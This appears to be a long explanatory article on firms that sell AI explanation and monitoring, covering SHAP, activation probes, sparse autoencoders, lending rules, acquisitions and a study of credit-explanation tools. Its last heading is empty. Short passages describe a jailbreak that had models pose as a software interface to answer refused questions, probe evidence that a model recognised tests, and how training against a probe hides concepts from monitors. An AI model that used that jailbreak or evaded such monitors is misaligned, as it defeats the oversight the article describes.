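# Interpretability and explainability as a commercial assurance product

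## What do firms sell when they sell AI explanation or interpretability?

Firms in the AI explanation and interpretability business sell software and services for working out why an AI model produced a particular output, monitoring models in use, and reading or altering their internal workings. Explainable-AI vendors, most of which date from before 2020, sell explanation and monitoring of predictive models, such as those that score loan applications or card payments. Interpretability startups, which investors have funded since 2024, sell products that read or change the internals of neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. Programmers write the procedure that trains a model, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Both kinds of firm have customers because nobody can tell what a model will do by looking at those numbers.

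In this trade, an explanation is a statement of which inputs or internal states led a model to a particular output. Hall, Cox, Dickerson and colleagues (2021), in *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, distinguish local explanations, which cover one customer or a small group, from global ones, which summarise how a model behaves across a whole portfolio. (All six worked for firms with a stake in the subject, including H2O.ai, which sells machine-learning software, and Discover, which lends money.) The most important quality of an explanation is its fidelity, or how accurately it describes what the model does. Readers cannot judge fidelity from the explanation alone, because a wrong explanation can be just as short and plausible as a right one.

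### The methods

Feature attribution gives each of a model's inputs a share of the credit or blame for the output. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a 60 per cent chance of repaying and gives one applicant 42 per cent. An attribution might divide the 18-point gap into 12 points down for high card balances, 8 down for two late payments and 2 up for income. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known family of these methods. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors.

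The numbers depend on how the method handles missing inputs, though they look like measurements. To find what the card balance contributed, the method has to run the model as though the balance were missing, so it substitutes something else, such as the balance of a reference applicant or a range of balances from other customers. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) compares several such methods, which all use Shapley's rule but can give different answers. *The Explanation Game* (2019) presents a simple model for which SHAP gives substantial credit to an input that has no effect on the model's output.

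Attribution of this sort can work from inputs and outputs alone, but the startups' methods need access to the model's internals. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number called an activation. Mechanistic interpretability examines such internal parts to study how a network computes its outputs. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with a toy network of three neurons, whose average activations over many texts about cats might be [0.8, 0, 0.35]. A real language model has thousands of activations for every word or so that it processes.

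A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind treats the cat average as a direction in space and measures how closely new activations point the same way. In the toy network, an input with activations [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] has a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the cat direction, where 1 is a perfect match, and an input with activations [0.1, 0.9, 0] scores about 0.10. With a threshold between those two scores, the probe can sort cat texts from other texts. A firm could sell a probe that detects harmful intent in the same way.

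Probes began as a laboratory diagnostic for finding what information sits where in a trained network, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how later researchers turned them into safety monitors. They are attractive because they need little computation. The model has already computed its activations while answering, so a probe adds a little arithmetic, whereas the usual alternative runs a second language model over the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports large savings in computation on this basis, assuming that the activations take no extra computation to obtain. That assumption holds for whoever runs the model. A firm that rents a model over the internet normally receives text but no activations, so it cannot use a probe unless the developer runs one on its behalf.

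A probe finds only what its makers thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find the concepts that nobody listed in advance. Researchers had first hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, and mostly it did not. In the blog's illustration neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean cat, 1 and 3 chair, and 2 and 3 bread, so that no neuron means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations into many features, few of them active at once, in the hope that people can read them. Its training balances two demands: the features must suffice to rebuild the original activations, and there must be as few active features as possible. In the standard form, with activations h, rebuilt activations ĥ and features f, training minimises

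‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where λ sets how hard to press for few features. In the toy case the three firing pairs should come out as three features, and a person who looked at the texts that set off each one would label them cat, chair and bread.

The labels researchers give to features are the weak point. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no connection to religion. It is also now disputed whether a second network is needed to interpret the first. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of one open language model, Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range) already have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work solid but overstated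 in some ways.

Steering changes activations to change behaviour. Adding a multiple of the cat direction while the toy network is producing text should make it write more about cats, and subtracting it should make it write less about them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used steering when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers built a probe for signs that the model was registering a situation as a test and found them between 8 and 17 per cent of the time. They then suppressed the concept to see whether the model behaved differently.

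### Five products with similar names

A vendor that offers to help a customer "understand" a model may be selling any of five things, and a buyer who wants one of them can easily get another.

One product is an explanation of a single decision. The clearest case is the adverse action notice, the statement of main reasons that US law requires a lender to give anyone it refuses credit or offers worse terms. According to Hall and colleagues, the lender must accurately describe the inputs it actually considered and name the principal reasons, and official commentary suggests that more than four reasons may not be meaningful to a consumer. The notice need not state how or why an input counted against the applicant. The product is therefore a short ranked list, and its accuracy depends on whether those inputs actually lowered the score.

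Monitoring is a separate product that checks a deployed model's inputs, outputs or activations, flags or blocks problems, and sends the customer alerts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* recommends a cascade, in which a probe that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a slower check that uses more. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to understand the model. A probe can flag a conversation because its activations resemble those of earlier harmful conversations, without showing the customer how the model produced them.

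Firms also sell engineers tools for finding and fixing faults. When Goodfire announced its first funding in August 2024, it described a product for debugging and editing models, and compared its controls for steering output to brain surgery. It told developers to expect less retraining and less trial and error with prompts. Such a tool gives the engineer a lead, and the engineer acts on it and sees whether the fault goes away.

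Firms soon began to promote training guided by model internals. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (April 2025), which reads like a company release, describes the firm's platform, Ember, as helping customers train and align models as well as inspect them. According to the headline of a later Goodfire funding announcement, the money is "to Design Models with Interpretability". This kind of product changes the customer's model, which creates a risk that the other products don't. Suppose a developer penalises the toy network during training whenever its activations point in the cat direction. The rest of the training still rewards good predictions, and representing cats helps the network make them. So the network will probably store the concept in some other direction, as Astral Codex Ten explains. The probe would then stop detecting cats, even though the network handled them as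 before. Training against a probe may therefore make it less useful as a monitor.

The last product is a document for a regulator or a risk committee. Banks keep files on how they build, test and supervise their models, and Hall and colleagues note that global explanations often go into those files. Banks are under less pressure to keep them than outsiders might expect. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the older letter SR 11-7 in April 2026, is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* adds that non-compliance will not bring supervisory criticism. Still, Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* lists validation, documentation and vendor oversight among the core elements that remain. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency,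 another US bank regulator, gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and AI agents. The framework creates no new requirements, but it scores explainability, which Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes as whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for duties such as adverse action notices. A bank that buys a document probably wants something to show examiners when they ask.

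The same software can supply several of these. One set of SHAP values may go into the notice to the applicant, an engineer's chart and the risk committee's file. However, an error that hardly matters in the chart could be serious in the notice.

### When a tool becomes assurance

Assurance is evidence that a system meets a stated standard, provided for someone who must rely on that system. The word came to AI from accountancy, where it has a more precise meaning. Under the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts, a practitioner gathers sufficient and appropriate evidence and states a conclusion to increase the confidence of people other than the party responsible for what is being examined. Assurance therefore involves a claim, evidence, an assessor and a person who relies on the result. It also requires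 a standard to judge the claim against. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

Suppose a bank's fraud model starts blocking too many legitimate payments. An engineer runs an attribution tool, sees that the model relies heavily on the language setting of the customer's phone, removes that input and retests. False alarms fall. She has used the tool for debugging, not to assure anyone about the model. It gave her a lead that she checked herself, and a bad lead would have wasted only an afternoon.

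Six months later, the bank's risk committee has to decide whether to use the model in a new country. The engineer includes a new chart from the same tool in the approval paper. It shows no weight on phone language or nationality, and the committee approves the model partly because of it. The software hasn't changed, but its chart now serves as evidence for the claim that the model ignores nationality. The engineer, or arguably the vendor, is the assessor, and other people rely on the conclusion without testing it. A chart showing no such weight would earlier have led the engineer to try another tool, but it is the result the committee hoped for.

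The IAASB draws a similar line. Consulting work is generally for the client's use alone, and a service that meets the definition of assurance counts as assurance, not consulting. Under the accountants' rules, though, the chart would be poor assurance, because the committee had no criterion for how much weight on an input is too much and the engineer was vouching for her own repair. ICAEW's *Three-party relationship*, a guide from the English chartered accountants' institute, requires assessors to demonstrate their independence and warns about this kind of self-review. ICAEW's *The five elements* requires at least one intended reader other than the responsible party. A committee inside the same bank fits that requirement awkwardly, though accountants do allow such arrangements.

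Governments use the word "assurance" more loosely. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) accepts that developers and deploying firms, as well as outside providers, can carry out assurance. Much of the explanation trade probably falls between the two usages, because people approve systems based on a tool's output that no independent assessor has checked against a standard.

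### Who pays, and who bears a wrong answer

Up to five parties have a stake in a sale. The vendor makes the tool. The deploying firm uses a model on its customers or staff. The model developer built the model, and may be the deploying firm itself, as when a bank trains its own credit model. A regulator supervises the deploying firm. The affected person is the subject or recipient of the model's output, such as a loan applicant or a chatbot user.

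In lending, the firm that deploys the model pays. Among the startups, the customer can be the model developer, which may also be an investor. SVDaily lists Anthropic among Goodfire's backers and reports plans for joint work with developers of the most advanced models. ICAEW points out that the people who rely on an assessment can hire the assessor themselves, but a loan applicant has no practical way to do so. The regulator reads the results, and the affected person may never learn that a tool exists.

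Who is harmed by a wrong answer depends on the product. A bad debugging tool wastes an engineer's time, so the employer who pays for it finds out and can stop paying. A wrong reason on a credit refusal notice harms the applicant. She may spend a year paying down a card balance that had little to do with the decision, when the real cause was a mistake in her credit file that she could have corrected in a week. The law requires lenders to give accurate reasons, but a lender is at legal risk only if somebody notices the error, and neither the applicant nor an examiner can easily see inside the model. When a monitor misses a dangerous request, the victim may not be a party to any of the contracts involved.

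The buyer of an assurance product is usually a firm that wants to deploy an AI system, while the people who most need the assurance to be right are not customers. Monitoring vendors also have nothing to monitor until the customer deploys. This raises the questions of whether these vendors' business depends on deployment seeming safe, and whether that affects what they say about their products.

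## Which firms first sold explanations, and what became of them?

Lenders were the first large group of customers for AI explanations, because US law has required them since the 1970s to give reasons for refusing credit. Startups sold them software for meeting that requirement and for preparing the files that bank examiners read. Several of those startups have since sold themselves to larger software companies, and most of the others sell explanations together with another product, such as a credit model.

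### Why lenders needed reasons

Two laws govern the adverse action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, telling an applicant that her score was too low does not count as giving a reason. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the notice to name the agency that supplied the report and, if the lender used a credit score, to state the score and the key factors that lowered it.

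Older credit models made the reasons for a decision easy to find and to check by hand. A scorecard awards points for each fact about the applicant and adds them up. Suppose it gives up to 100 points for low card balances, 80 for a clean payment record and 40 for a long credit history, and an applicant gets 35, 60 and 35. She has lost 65 points on balances, 20 on payments and 5 on history, so the lender lists balances first on the notice and payments second.

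Machine-learning models don't assign fixed points to each factor. A late payment might count heavily against someone with a two-year credit history and hardly at all against someone with twenty years, so the lender needs a separate method, usually feature attribution, to estimate its effect on each applicant. According to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* by FinRegLab, a US research organisation that studies lending technology, lenders have to be able to identify what drives a model's predictions for one applicant, for groups of applicants such as minorities, and overall. They use the first in the adverse action notice, the second in tests for discrimination and the third in their file on the model. FinRegLab also notes that federal credit rules force lenders to settle these questions earlier than firms in other sectors.

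Demand for the file on the model had a separate source, the guidance on model risk that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7, told banks to have people who had not built a model challenge it, to check that its design made sense, and to keep comparing its predictions with what happened. A validator can check the design of a scorecard by reading it, but for a model made of a thousand decision trees she needs software to show how the inputs matter, and the vendors sold such software. The guidance also covered models that banks bought from outside. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the US law firm Orrick, banks and their service providers came to rely heavily on the guidance.

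### The firms

FinRegLab worked with two Stanford professors, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, to test diagnostic tools from seven companies: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. They found that some tools were reliable for some tasks, but none was best at everything. These companies are a fair sample of the industry in the early 2020s.

Zest AI is the oldest of these firms. Douglas Merrill, a former chief information officer of Google, started it in 2009 as ZestFinance, and it made loans before selling underwriting software to banks and credit unions. A lender that buys from Zest gets a credit model along with the reasons for each refusal, so it never has to decide how much to pay for the reasons alone. Zest raised $200 million in December 2024, with the investment firm Insight Partners as the main backer.

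H2O.ai, founded in 2012, sells a general platform for building machine-learning models, with explanation as one of its features. Commonwealth Bank of Australia led H2O.ai's $100 million funding round in 2021.

Fiddler, Arthur and TruEra followed in 2018 and 2019 and came closer to selling explanation as a product, with software that worked with whatever model the customer already had. Their founders had encountered the problem in earlier jobs. Krishna Gade of Fiddler had worked on explaining Facebook's news feed to its users, Adam Wenchel of Arthur had run AI work at the bank Capital One, and Anupam Datta of TruEra had published research on attribution at Carnegie Mellon University. Fiddler raised $32 million in 2021, and the next year TruEra raised $25 million and Arthur $42 million.

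Stratyfy and SolasAI are smaller and stayed closer to lending. Stratyfy builds credit models that people can read directly, which removes much of the need to explain them afterwards. SolasAI searches for versions of a lender's model that treat protected groups more evenly without losing much accuracy. Its founder, Nicholas Schmidt, co-wrote the fair-lending paper by Hall and colleagues.

All of these firms competed with free software. Lundberg and Lee released SHAP as open source, and FinRegLab tested several open-source tools alongside the commercial ones. A bank with competent data scientists can therefore compute its own attributions for only the cost of their time. A vendor can charge for the rest of the service, which is the dashboards, alerts, paperwork and somebody to call when an examiner asks a question.

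### What is left of the rules

The vendors' best sales document was Circular 2022-03, on credit decisions based on complex algorithms, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published in June 2022. The CFPB writes Regulation B. As Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents* summarises the circular, lenders who use such algorithms in any part of a credit decision still owe applicants a proper notice. In a footnote, the CFPB noted that explanations computed after the fact, as the vendors' were, only approximate a model, and that a lender must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against ticking a reason on its sample form when the real reason was something else.

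The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said that it will issue guidance only where this is necessary and reduces the cost of compliance, that it has little need of guidance because it is cutting back enforcement, and that nobody was entitled to rely on non-binding documents. The notice does not argue that either circular was wrong, and it adds that a withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The bureau appears to have issued no replacement, and CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* still lists the 2022 circular.

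The duty survives because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The CFPB has since rewritten parts of Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, but the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of them to notices. One of those changes hurts the vendors because it ends the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking policy that fell harder on a protected group. Software that finds less discriminatory versions of a model was partly a defence against that test. Lenders have lost that federal reason to buy it, but they may still want it because of state law or in case the next administration reverses the change.

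SR 11-7 is also gone. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with guidance that, as the previous section noted, banks can ignore without supervisory criticism. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which covered the vendors' home market. The new guidance still discusses how banks should validate vendor products, which in principle include explanation software.

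It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. That left a gap where banks were starting to spend. The OCC partly filled it on 4 November 2026 with its framework for examiners, which has 16 components under six headings, one of which is assurance, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). Examiners may check, among other things, whether a bank keeps records good enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions and whether it can suspend the system. US regulators had already been asking banks whether they can track and audit what their agents decide, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources.

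State law has created some new demand. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 an amended Colorado law will require banks to disclose when AI affects a decision about a customer, show her all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and give her a way to correct mistakes. This would help an applicant with a mistake in her credit file more than a list of four reasons would. But a bank can hand over all the data without working out which items mattered, so the law may help firms that keep records more than firms that compute attributions.

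As of late 2026, lenders must still give accurate reasons, but federal regulators have withdrawn the document that told lenders to check the methods used to produce them. FinRegLab had hoped regulators would instead specify what qualities an explanation method should have. The withdrawal probably does little to reduce demand for reasons to print on the notice, but it weakens the case for paying extra to make sure those reasons are right.

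### From scores to agents

Language models created a technical problem for the vendors before the rules changed. A credit model takes in perhaps a few dozen facts and produces one number, which attribution divides among those facts. A chatbot takes in thousands of words and produces a page of text. An agent, a language model that can use tools such as email or a code editor, may take fifty steps before it causes harm. If an agent deletes a database, the contribution of each word in the prompt is not the explanation its manager wants.

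The vendors moved to monitoring. Arthur moved early, releasing Shield in May 2023, a product that sat between users and a language model and blocked bad prompts and answers. In the same period, TruEra turned to scoring the output of applications built on language models. Fiddler had once been used to explain credit scores, but by November 2026 Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, described it as a startup that specialises in securing AI agents.

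Fiddler's current software tests an agent before launch, trying combinations of models and settings to find the least risky one. If the agent misbehaves, developers can trace its steps to find the one that went wrong. After launch, a set of Fiddler's own models, called Centor, screens prompts and outputs. Fiddler claims this adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request, according to Deutscher.

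The word "explainability" remained in use after the sale, but its meaning changed. In its announcement of the purchase, CrowdStrike (2026), a cybersecurity company, promises software that shows why agents make their decisions, and its chief executive, George Kurtz, calls Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent". The software records the agent's decisions, written reasoning and tool calls. Such a log is useful to an engineer because it can show, for example, that an agent read a forged invoice just before it sent a payment. But the written reasoning is more output from the same model, and it may not describe the computation that produced the payment. A flight recorder is similarly limited, since it gives investigators evidence from which they must work out why a plane crashed.

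New entrants don't sell explanations. White Circle, a Paris startup with about 20 staff, raised $11 million in May 2026. Its founder, Denis Shilov, had become known in late 2024 for a single prompt that got every leading model to answer questions it should have refused, by telling it to behave like a software interface that returns whatever is requested instead of a chatbot. His company's product is a filter between a customer's users and the customer's chosen AI model. *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026) describes the filter checking inputs and outputs in real time against the customer's own policies, so that a shop could stop its chatbot from promising refunds it can't give. White Circle does this checking with its own specialised AI models, according to SiliconANGLE's *White Circle raises $11M to help companies secure and monitor AI model*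 (2026).

White Circle reads only text, so it can work with a model that the customer rents over the internet, but it cannot detect when a model gives a harmless answer while its activations show something alarming. This hardly matters for refunds and leaked account numbers, because the harm is in the text. The company says it has processed more than a billion requests. Its customers include Lovable, which makes software for building apps with AI, and some financial and legal firms.

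Shilov's main selling point is independence from model developers. He told Nolan that developers charge for the text they process even when a model refuses a request, which gives them less reason to block abuse early, and he asked why anyone would trust Anthropic to judge its own models' outputs. His argument has some merit, but his backers include an OpenAI executive, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Anthropic and the chief scientist of Mistral, a French model developer. They invested as individuals in a small round, and there is no sign that they influence what the filter flags, though an accountant would still want the connection disclosed.

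### Who bought them

The purchases began in earnest in 2024.

| Firm | Buyer | Announced or reported | Price | What happened to the product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DarwinAI | Apple | March 2024, in press reports | Not disclosed | Staff reportedly joined Apple's AI group |
| TruEra | Snowflake | May 2024 | Not disclosed | Part of Snowflake's data platform |
| Aporia | Coralogix | December 2024 | Not disclosed | Part of Coralogix's monitoring service |
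| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260 million (reported) | Filters for generative AI, for CrowdStrike's security range |
| Galileo | Cisco | Spring 2026 | Not disclosed | To join Splunk, Cisco's monitoring software |
| Arize | Dynatrace | August 2026 | $915 million | Continues for now, with integration to follow |
| Fiddler | CrowdStrike | November 2026 | About $400 million (reported) | To become Falcon Observe |

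DarwinAI began in Waterloo, Ontario, with research on explaining neural networks, but by the time Apple bought it, it was selling visual inspection to electronics factories. Apple rarely announces small purchases and gave no details of this one.

The Fiddler price is an estimate. Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that CrowdStrike is paying $495 million for Fiddler and Dreadnode together, and Fiddler is thought to account for about four-fifths of that. The sale had not closed by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026) reported that the chipmaker AMD was pairing Fiddler's software with its own products.

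Arize, the most expensive of the seven, was founded in 2020 and sells tools for evaluating AI applications and monitoring them in use. Whiting (2026), in *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*, reports that Dynatrace, which had just agreed to buy Arize for $915 million, expects the market for this kind of monitoring to pass $10 billion by 2030. Daws (2026), in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*, reports that the deal is complete. Dynatrace promises in its announcement to keep supporting Arize's two products while it builds their capabilities into its platform.

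Customers seem to want that. Steve Koelpin, an engineer who works on AI monitoring at a large US company, said in TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* that the acquisitions that work "are the ones that disappear into the platform", because every firm already has too many dashboards.

### Was anyone willing to pay for explanation?

Hardly anyone seems to have built a large business on explanation alone. Zest sells it inside a credit model and H2O.ai inside a toolkit, and the firms that came closest to selling it separately moved to monitoring. The purchase prices of $915 million and $400 million are poor evidence of what a bank would have paid for a good attribution tool in 2021, because a buyer in 2026 was paying for a position in the market for AI agents. Compliance features also commonly end up inside larger products, and that doesn't make them worthless.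 The free competitor explains some of the pattern too.

I find the free competitor insufficient, though, because open-source tools exist for monitoring as well; Arize gives one away itself.

A better explanation is who bears the loss when the tool is wrong. Torsten Volk, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget about a model that filled gaps in financial reports with invented numbers, which executives then used to make investment decisions. The company that deployed the model bore the loss, so it has good reason to pay for a tool that would have caught the problem. As the previous section explained, a wrong reason on a refusal notice mostly harms the applicant, and the CFPB has looked less hard for such errors since May 2025.

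Demand for evidence to show overseers has lasted better than demand for accurate attributions. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), from another US law firm, quotes the regulator naming "lack of explainability" among the problems of advanced AI. The regulator's report also said banks might consider using such systems more widely for material financial decisions. CrowdStrike's announcement addresses the same concern by offering Fiddler's records as evidence for compliance and audits. Kurtz's sales argument is that a company needs an answer when a regulator or its own board asks what an agent did.

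## Do the explanations sold to lenders give the right reasons?

In the main public test of the explanation tools sold to lenders, some tools identified inputs that had counted against an applicant, and others did little better than choosing inputs at random. Even with SHAP, the method behind most of these tools, the lender or its vendor has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, and that choice can change the reasons the applicant gets.

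### How SHAP divides up a score

For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have reference values, such as the average applicant's. The second bracket is the change in output when input i switches from the reference value to the applicant's own. That change can depend on which inputs have already switched, so the first bracket weights the groups to count every possible order of switching equally.

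With two inputs there are only two orders, so the sum is easy to do by hand. Suppose a lender's model scores risk as twice the number of late payments plus card utilisation (the share of the credit limit in use) in tenths. Our applicant has three late payments and 90 per cent utilisation, so she scores 2 × 3 + 9 = 15. The average applicant has one late payment and 60 per cent utilisation and scores 8. SHAP divides the 7-point difference between the two inputs.

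If late payments switch first, the score rises from 8 to 12, and utilisation then raises it to 15. If utilisation switches first, the score rises from 8 to 11, and late payments then raise it to 15. In either order, late payments add 4 points and utilisation adds 3, so their Shapley values are 4 and 3, and late payments are the leading reason.

The two orders agree because this model only adds its inputs' contributions together. Machine-learning models also use combinations of inputs. Suppose the model multiplied late payments by utilisation, so that the average applicant scored 6 and ours scored 27. Utilisation would add 3 points if it switched first (6 to 9) and 9 points if it switched second (18 to 27). SHAP takes the average and gives utilisation 6 points and late payments 15. This is a reasonable way to split the 21-point difference, but utilisation did not add 6 points in either order.

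A model with hundreds of inputs has far too many groups to run them all, so the software approximates the sum.

### Compared with whom?

Now suppose the lender compares the same applicant with people it barely approved, who average half a late payment and 30 per cent utilisation.

| Compared with | Reference score | Points for late payments | Points for utilisation | Leading reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
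| The average applicant | 8 | 4 | 3 | Late payments |
| Applicants just above the cut-off | 4 | 5 | 6 | Utilisation |

The applicant and the model are the same in both rows, and the arithmetic is right in both.

According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, the US rule Regulation B gives lenders two example methods for choosing reasons. A lender may look for the inputs on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. This standard is strange because the two examples can give different results.

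The choice matters to the applicant because she could pay down her cards within months, while late payments stay on her file for years. With two inputs, the notice would list both and only the order would change. With hundreds of inputs and room for about four reasons, the comparison group can determine which reasons appear at all. A refused applicant wants to know why she missed the pass mark. The pass-mark comparison seems closer to answering that, but the rules don't give it priority.

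The applicant can't see the choice from the notice either. Under the CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, the lender may list "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether hers was too short.

### How the tools did on real credit files

Researchers from FinRegLab and Stanford tested the seven companies' tools and reported the results in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023). They first published it in April 2022 and updated it in July 2023.

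The researchers started with credit-bureau records on 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017 and selected people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. They used more than 600,000 of these applicants to train and test models that predicted serious default within two years. Two simple models used 44 inputs: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, and a small neural network. Two complex models used all 652 inputs: a larger neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Every vendor had the same four models to explain, and four vendors also built their own models.

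The researchers treated an applicant as refused if a model put her chance of default above 10 per cent. They drew 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model would have refused and asked each vendor for the four inputs that did most to cause each refusal. Five vendors did this. A sixth took part only in a later task, and the seventh did not take part in this portion of the study. The researchers also produced four sets of reasons with free software, for nine in all.

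The nine sets came from three approaches:

- Four sets, three of them from vendors, used SHAP and listed the inputs that had pushed predicted risk up the most.
- Two sets, one from a vendor, used SHAP but ranked inputs by the size of their effect, whichever way they had pushed.
- Three sets, one from a vendor, used LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs around the applicant's own values and takes the reasons from that.

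Nobody knew the true reasons for any refusal, so the researchers measured fidelity with two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for the applicant's nearest neighbour, the person whose file most closely matched hers on the four listed inputs. If the model would have approved the neighbour, something other than those inputs must have mattered. In the second, they improved each of the four inputs and measured how far predicted risk fell. For comparison, they ran both tests on four inputs picked at random.

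| Reasons from | Neighbours approved, complex models | Change in predicted default, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Change in predicted default, logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, risk-raising inputs only | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random inputs | 33% | 0 | 27% | +1 point |

A good set of reasons has few approved neighbours, and improving the inputs it lists greatly lowers predicted default. On the complex models, the sets that used SHAP to list risk-raising inputs did well on both measures, beating random inputs every time. They also beat the inputs most correlated with those they listed, which is a harder test. LIME did badly. Improving the inputs it listed slightly raised predicted risk on average, and in its worst set 42 per cent of neighbours would have got the card, more than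 with random inputs.

The two SHAP sets that ranked inputs by the size of their effect fell in between, with 15 to 24 per cent of neighbours approved, probably because this ranking can include factors that helped the applicant. Suppose an applicant's twenty-year credit history lowered her predicted risk by 5 points and her late payments raised it by 3. Ranking by size would put the credit history first. The lender could then print "length of credit history" on the notice, and because the notice need not say how a factor counted, she would take it as a reason for her refusal. One vendor submitted reasons ranked this way, but it may not have sold them to clients in that form, since several companies did tasks for the study that went beyond the services they offered at the time.

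Free software did about as well as the vendors' tools. The method and the way of ranking mattered much more than who built the tool. A lender whose data scientist ran the free SHAP package and kept only the inputs that raised risk would have matched the best vendors. Two of the five vendors were in the weaker group.

The results for the logistic regression are harder to interpret because the two tests favoured different tools. LIME did best on the test of improving inputs, and SHAP did best on the neighbour test. Blattner and colleagues suggest that LIME did better here because its straight-line approximation suits a simple model. Both tests are sensible measures of fidelity, so a vendor could truthfully advertise whichever result it preferred.

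### Real reasons, but small ones

When the researchers improved all four inputs listed by the best kind of SHAP tool, the complex models approved only 13 per cent of the applicants they had refused, compared with 2 per cent when random inputs were improved. The listed reasons did affect the decisions, but they explained only part of most refusals. Some of these applicants were far from approval, and the researchers kept every change within the range of values in the data, so they did not test how much a determined borrower could improve. It may also be that a model with 652 inputs often has no four principal reasons, because it puts a little weight on hundreds of inputs.

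The good tools also disagreed with each other. For the same applicant and complex model, two tools that used SHAP to list the inputs that raised risk shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons. They shared an average of 2.4 on the logistic regression, although anyone can read that model's weights directly.

Blattner and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to fine detail in the data. One tool may list 60-day late payments on a mortgage where another lists 90-day late payments, and a lender would probably print the same words for both. When the researchers sorted the inputs into 14 broader categories based on the kind of information, the number of shared reasons rose from 1.8 to about 2.3. It rose to 3.1 with four categories based on the kind of loan.

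The paper concludes that broader categories and correlations between inputs resolve most of the disagreement. An overlap of 2.3 reasons out of four doesn't support that, because the tools still differ on 1.7. An overlap of 3.1 does, but four categories are too few for the test to mean much. With those categories, pairs drawn from all nine sets, including the poor ones, shared 3.5 reasons, more than the good tools shared with each other. The correlations are better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reasons from different good tools had an average correlation of 45 on the complex models, against 17 for random pairs of inputs. The good tools were probably describing overlapping parts of the applicant's file in different terms.

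Changing the model also changes the reasons. When the same kind of SHAP tool was used on the XGBoost model and the larger neural network, about 30 per cent of the reasons matched. Both sets of reasons may still be accurate, because two models can reach similar predictions from different patterns in the data. Someone who sends the same application to two lenders may therefore get two accurate notices with little in common. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, the reasons for the same customer can change even when a lender only refreshes its model with new data, and lenders should test for this.

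### Advice for the applicant

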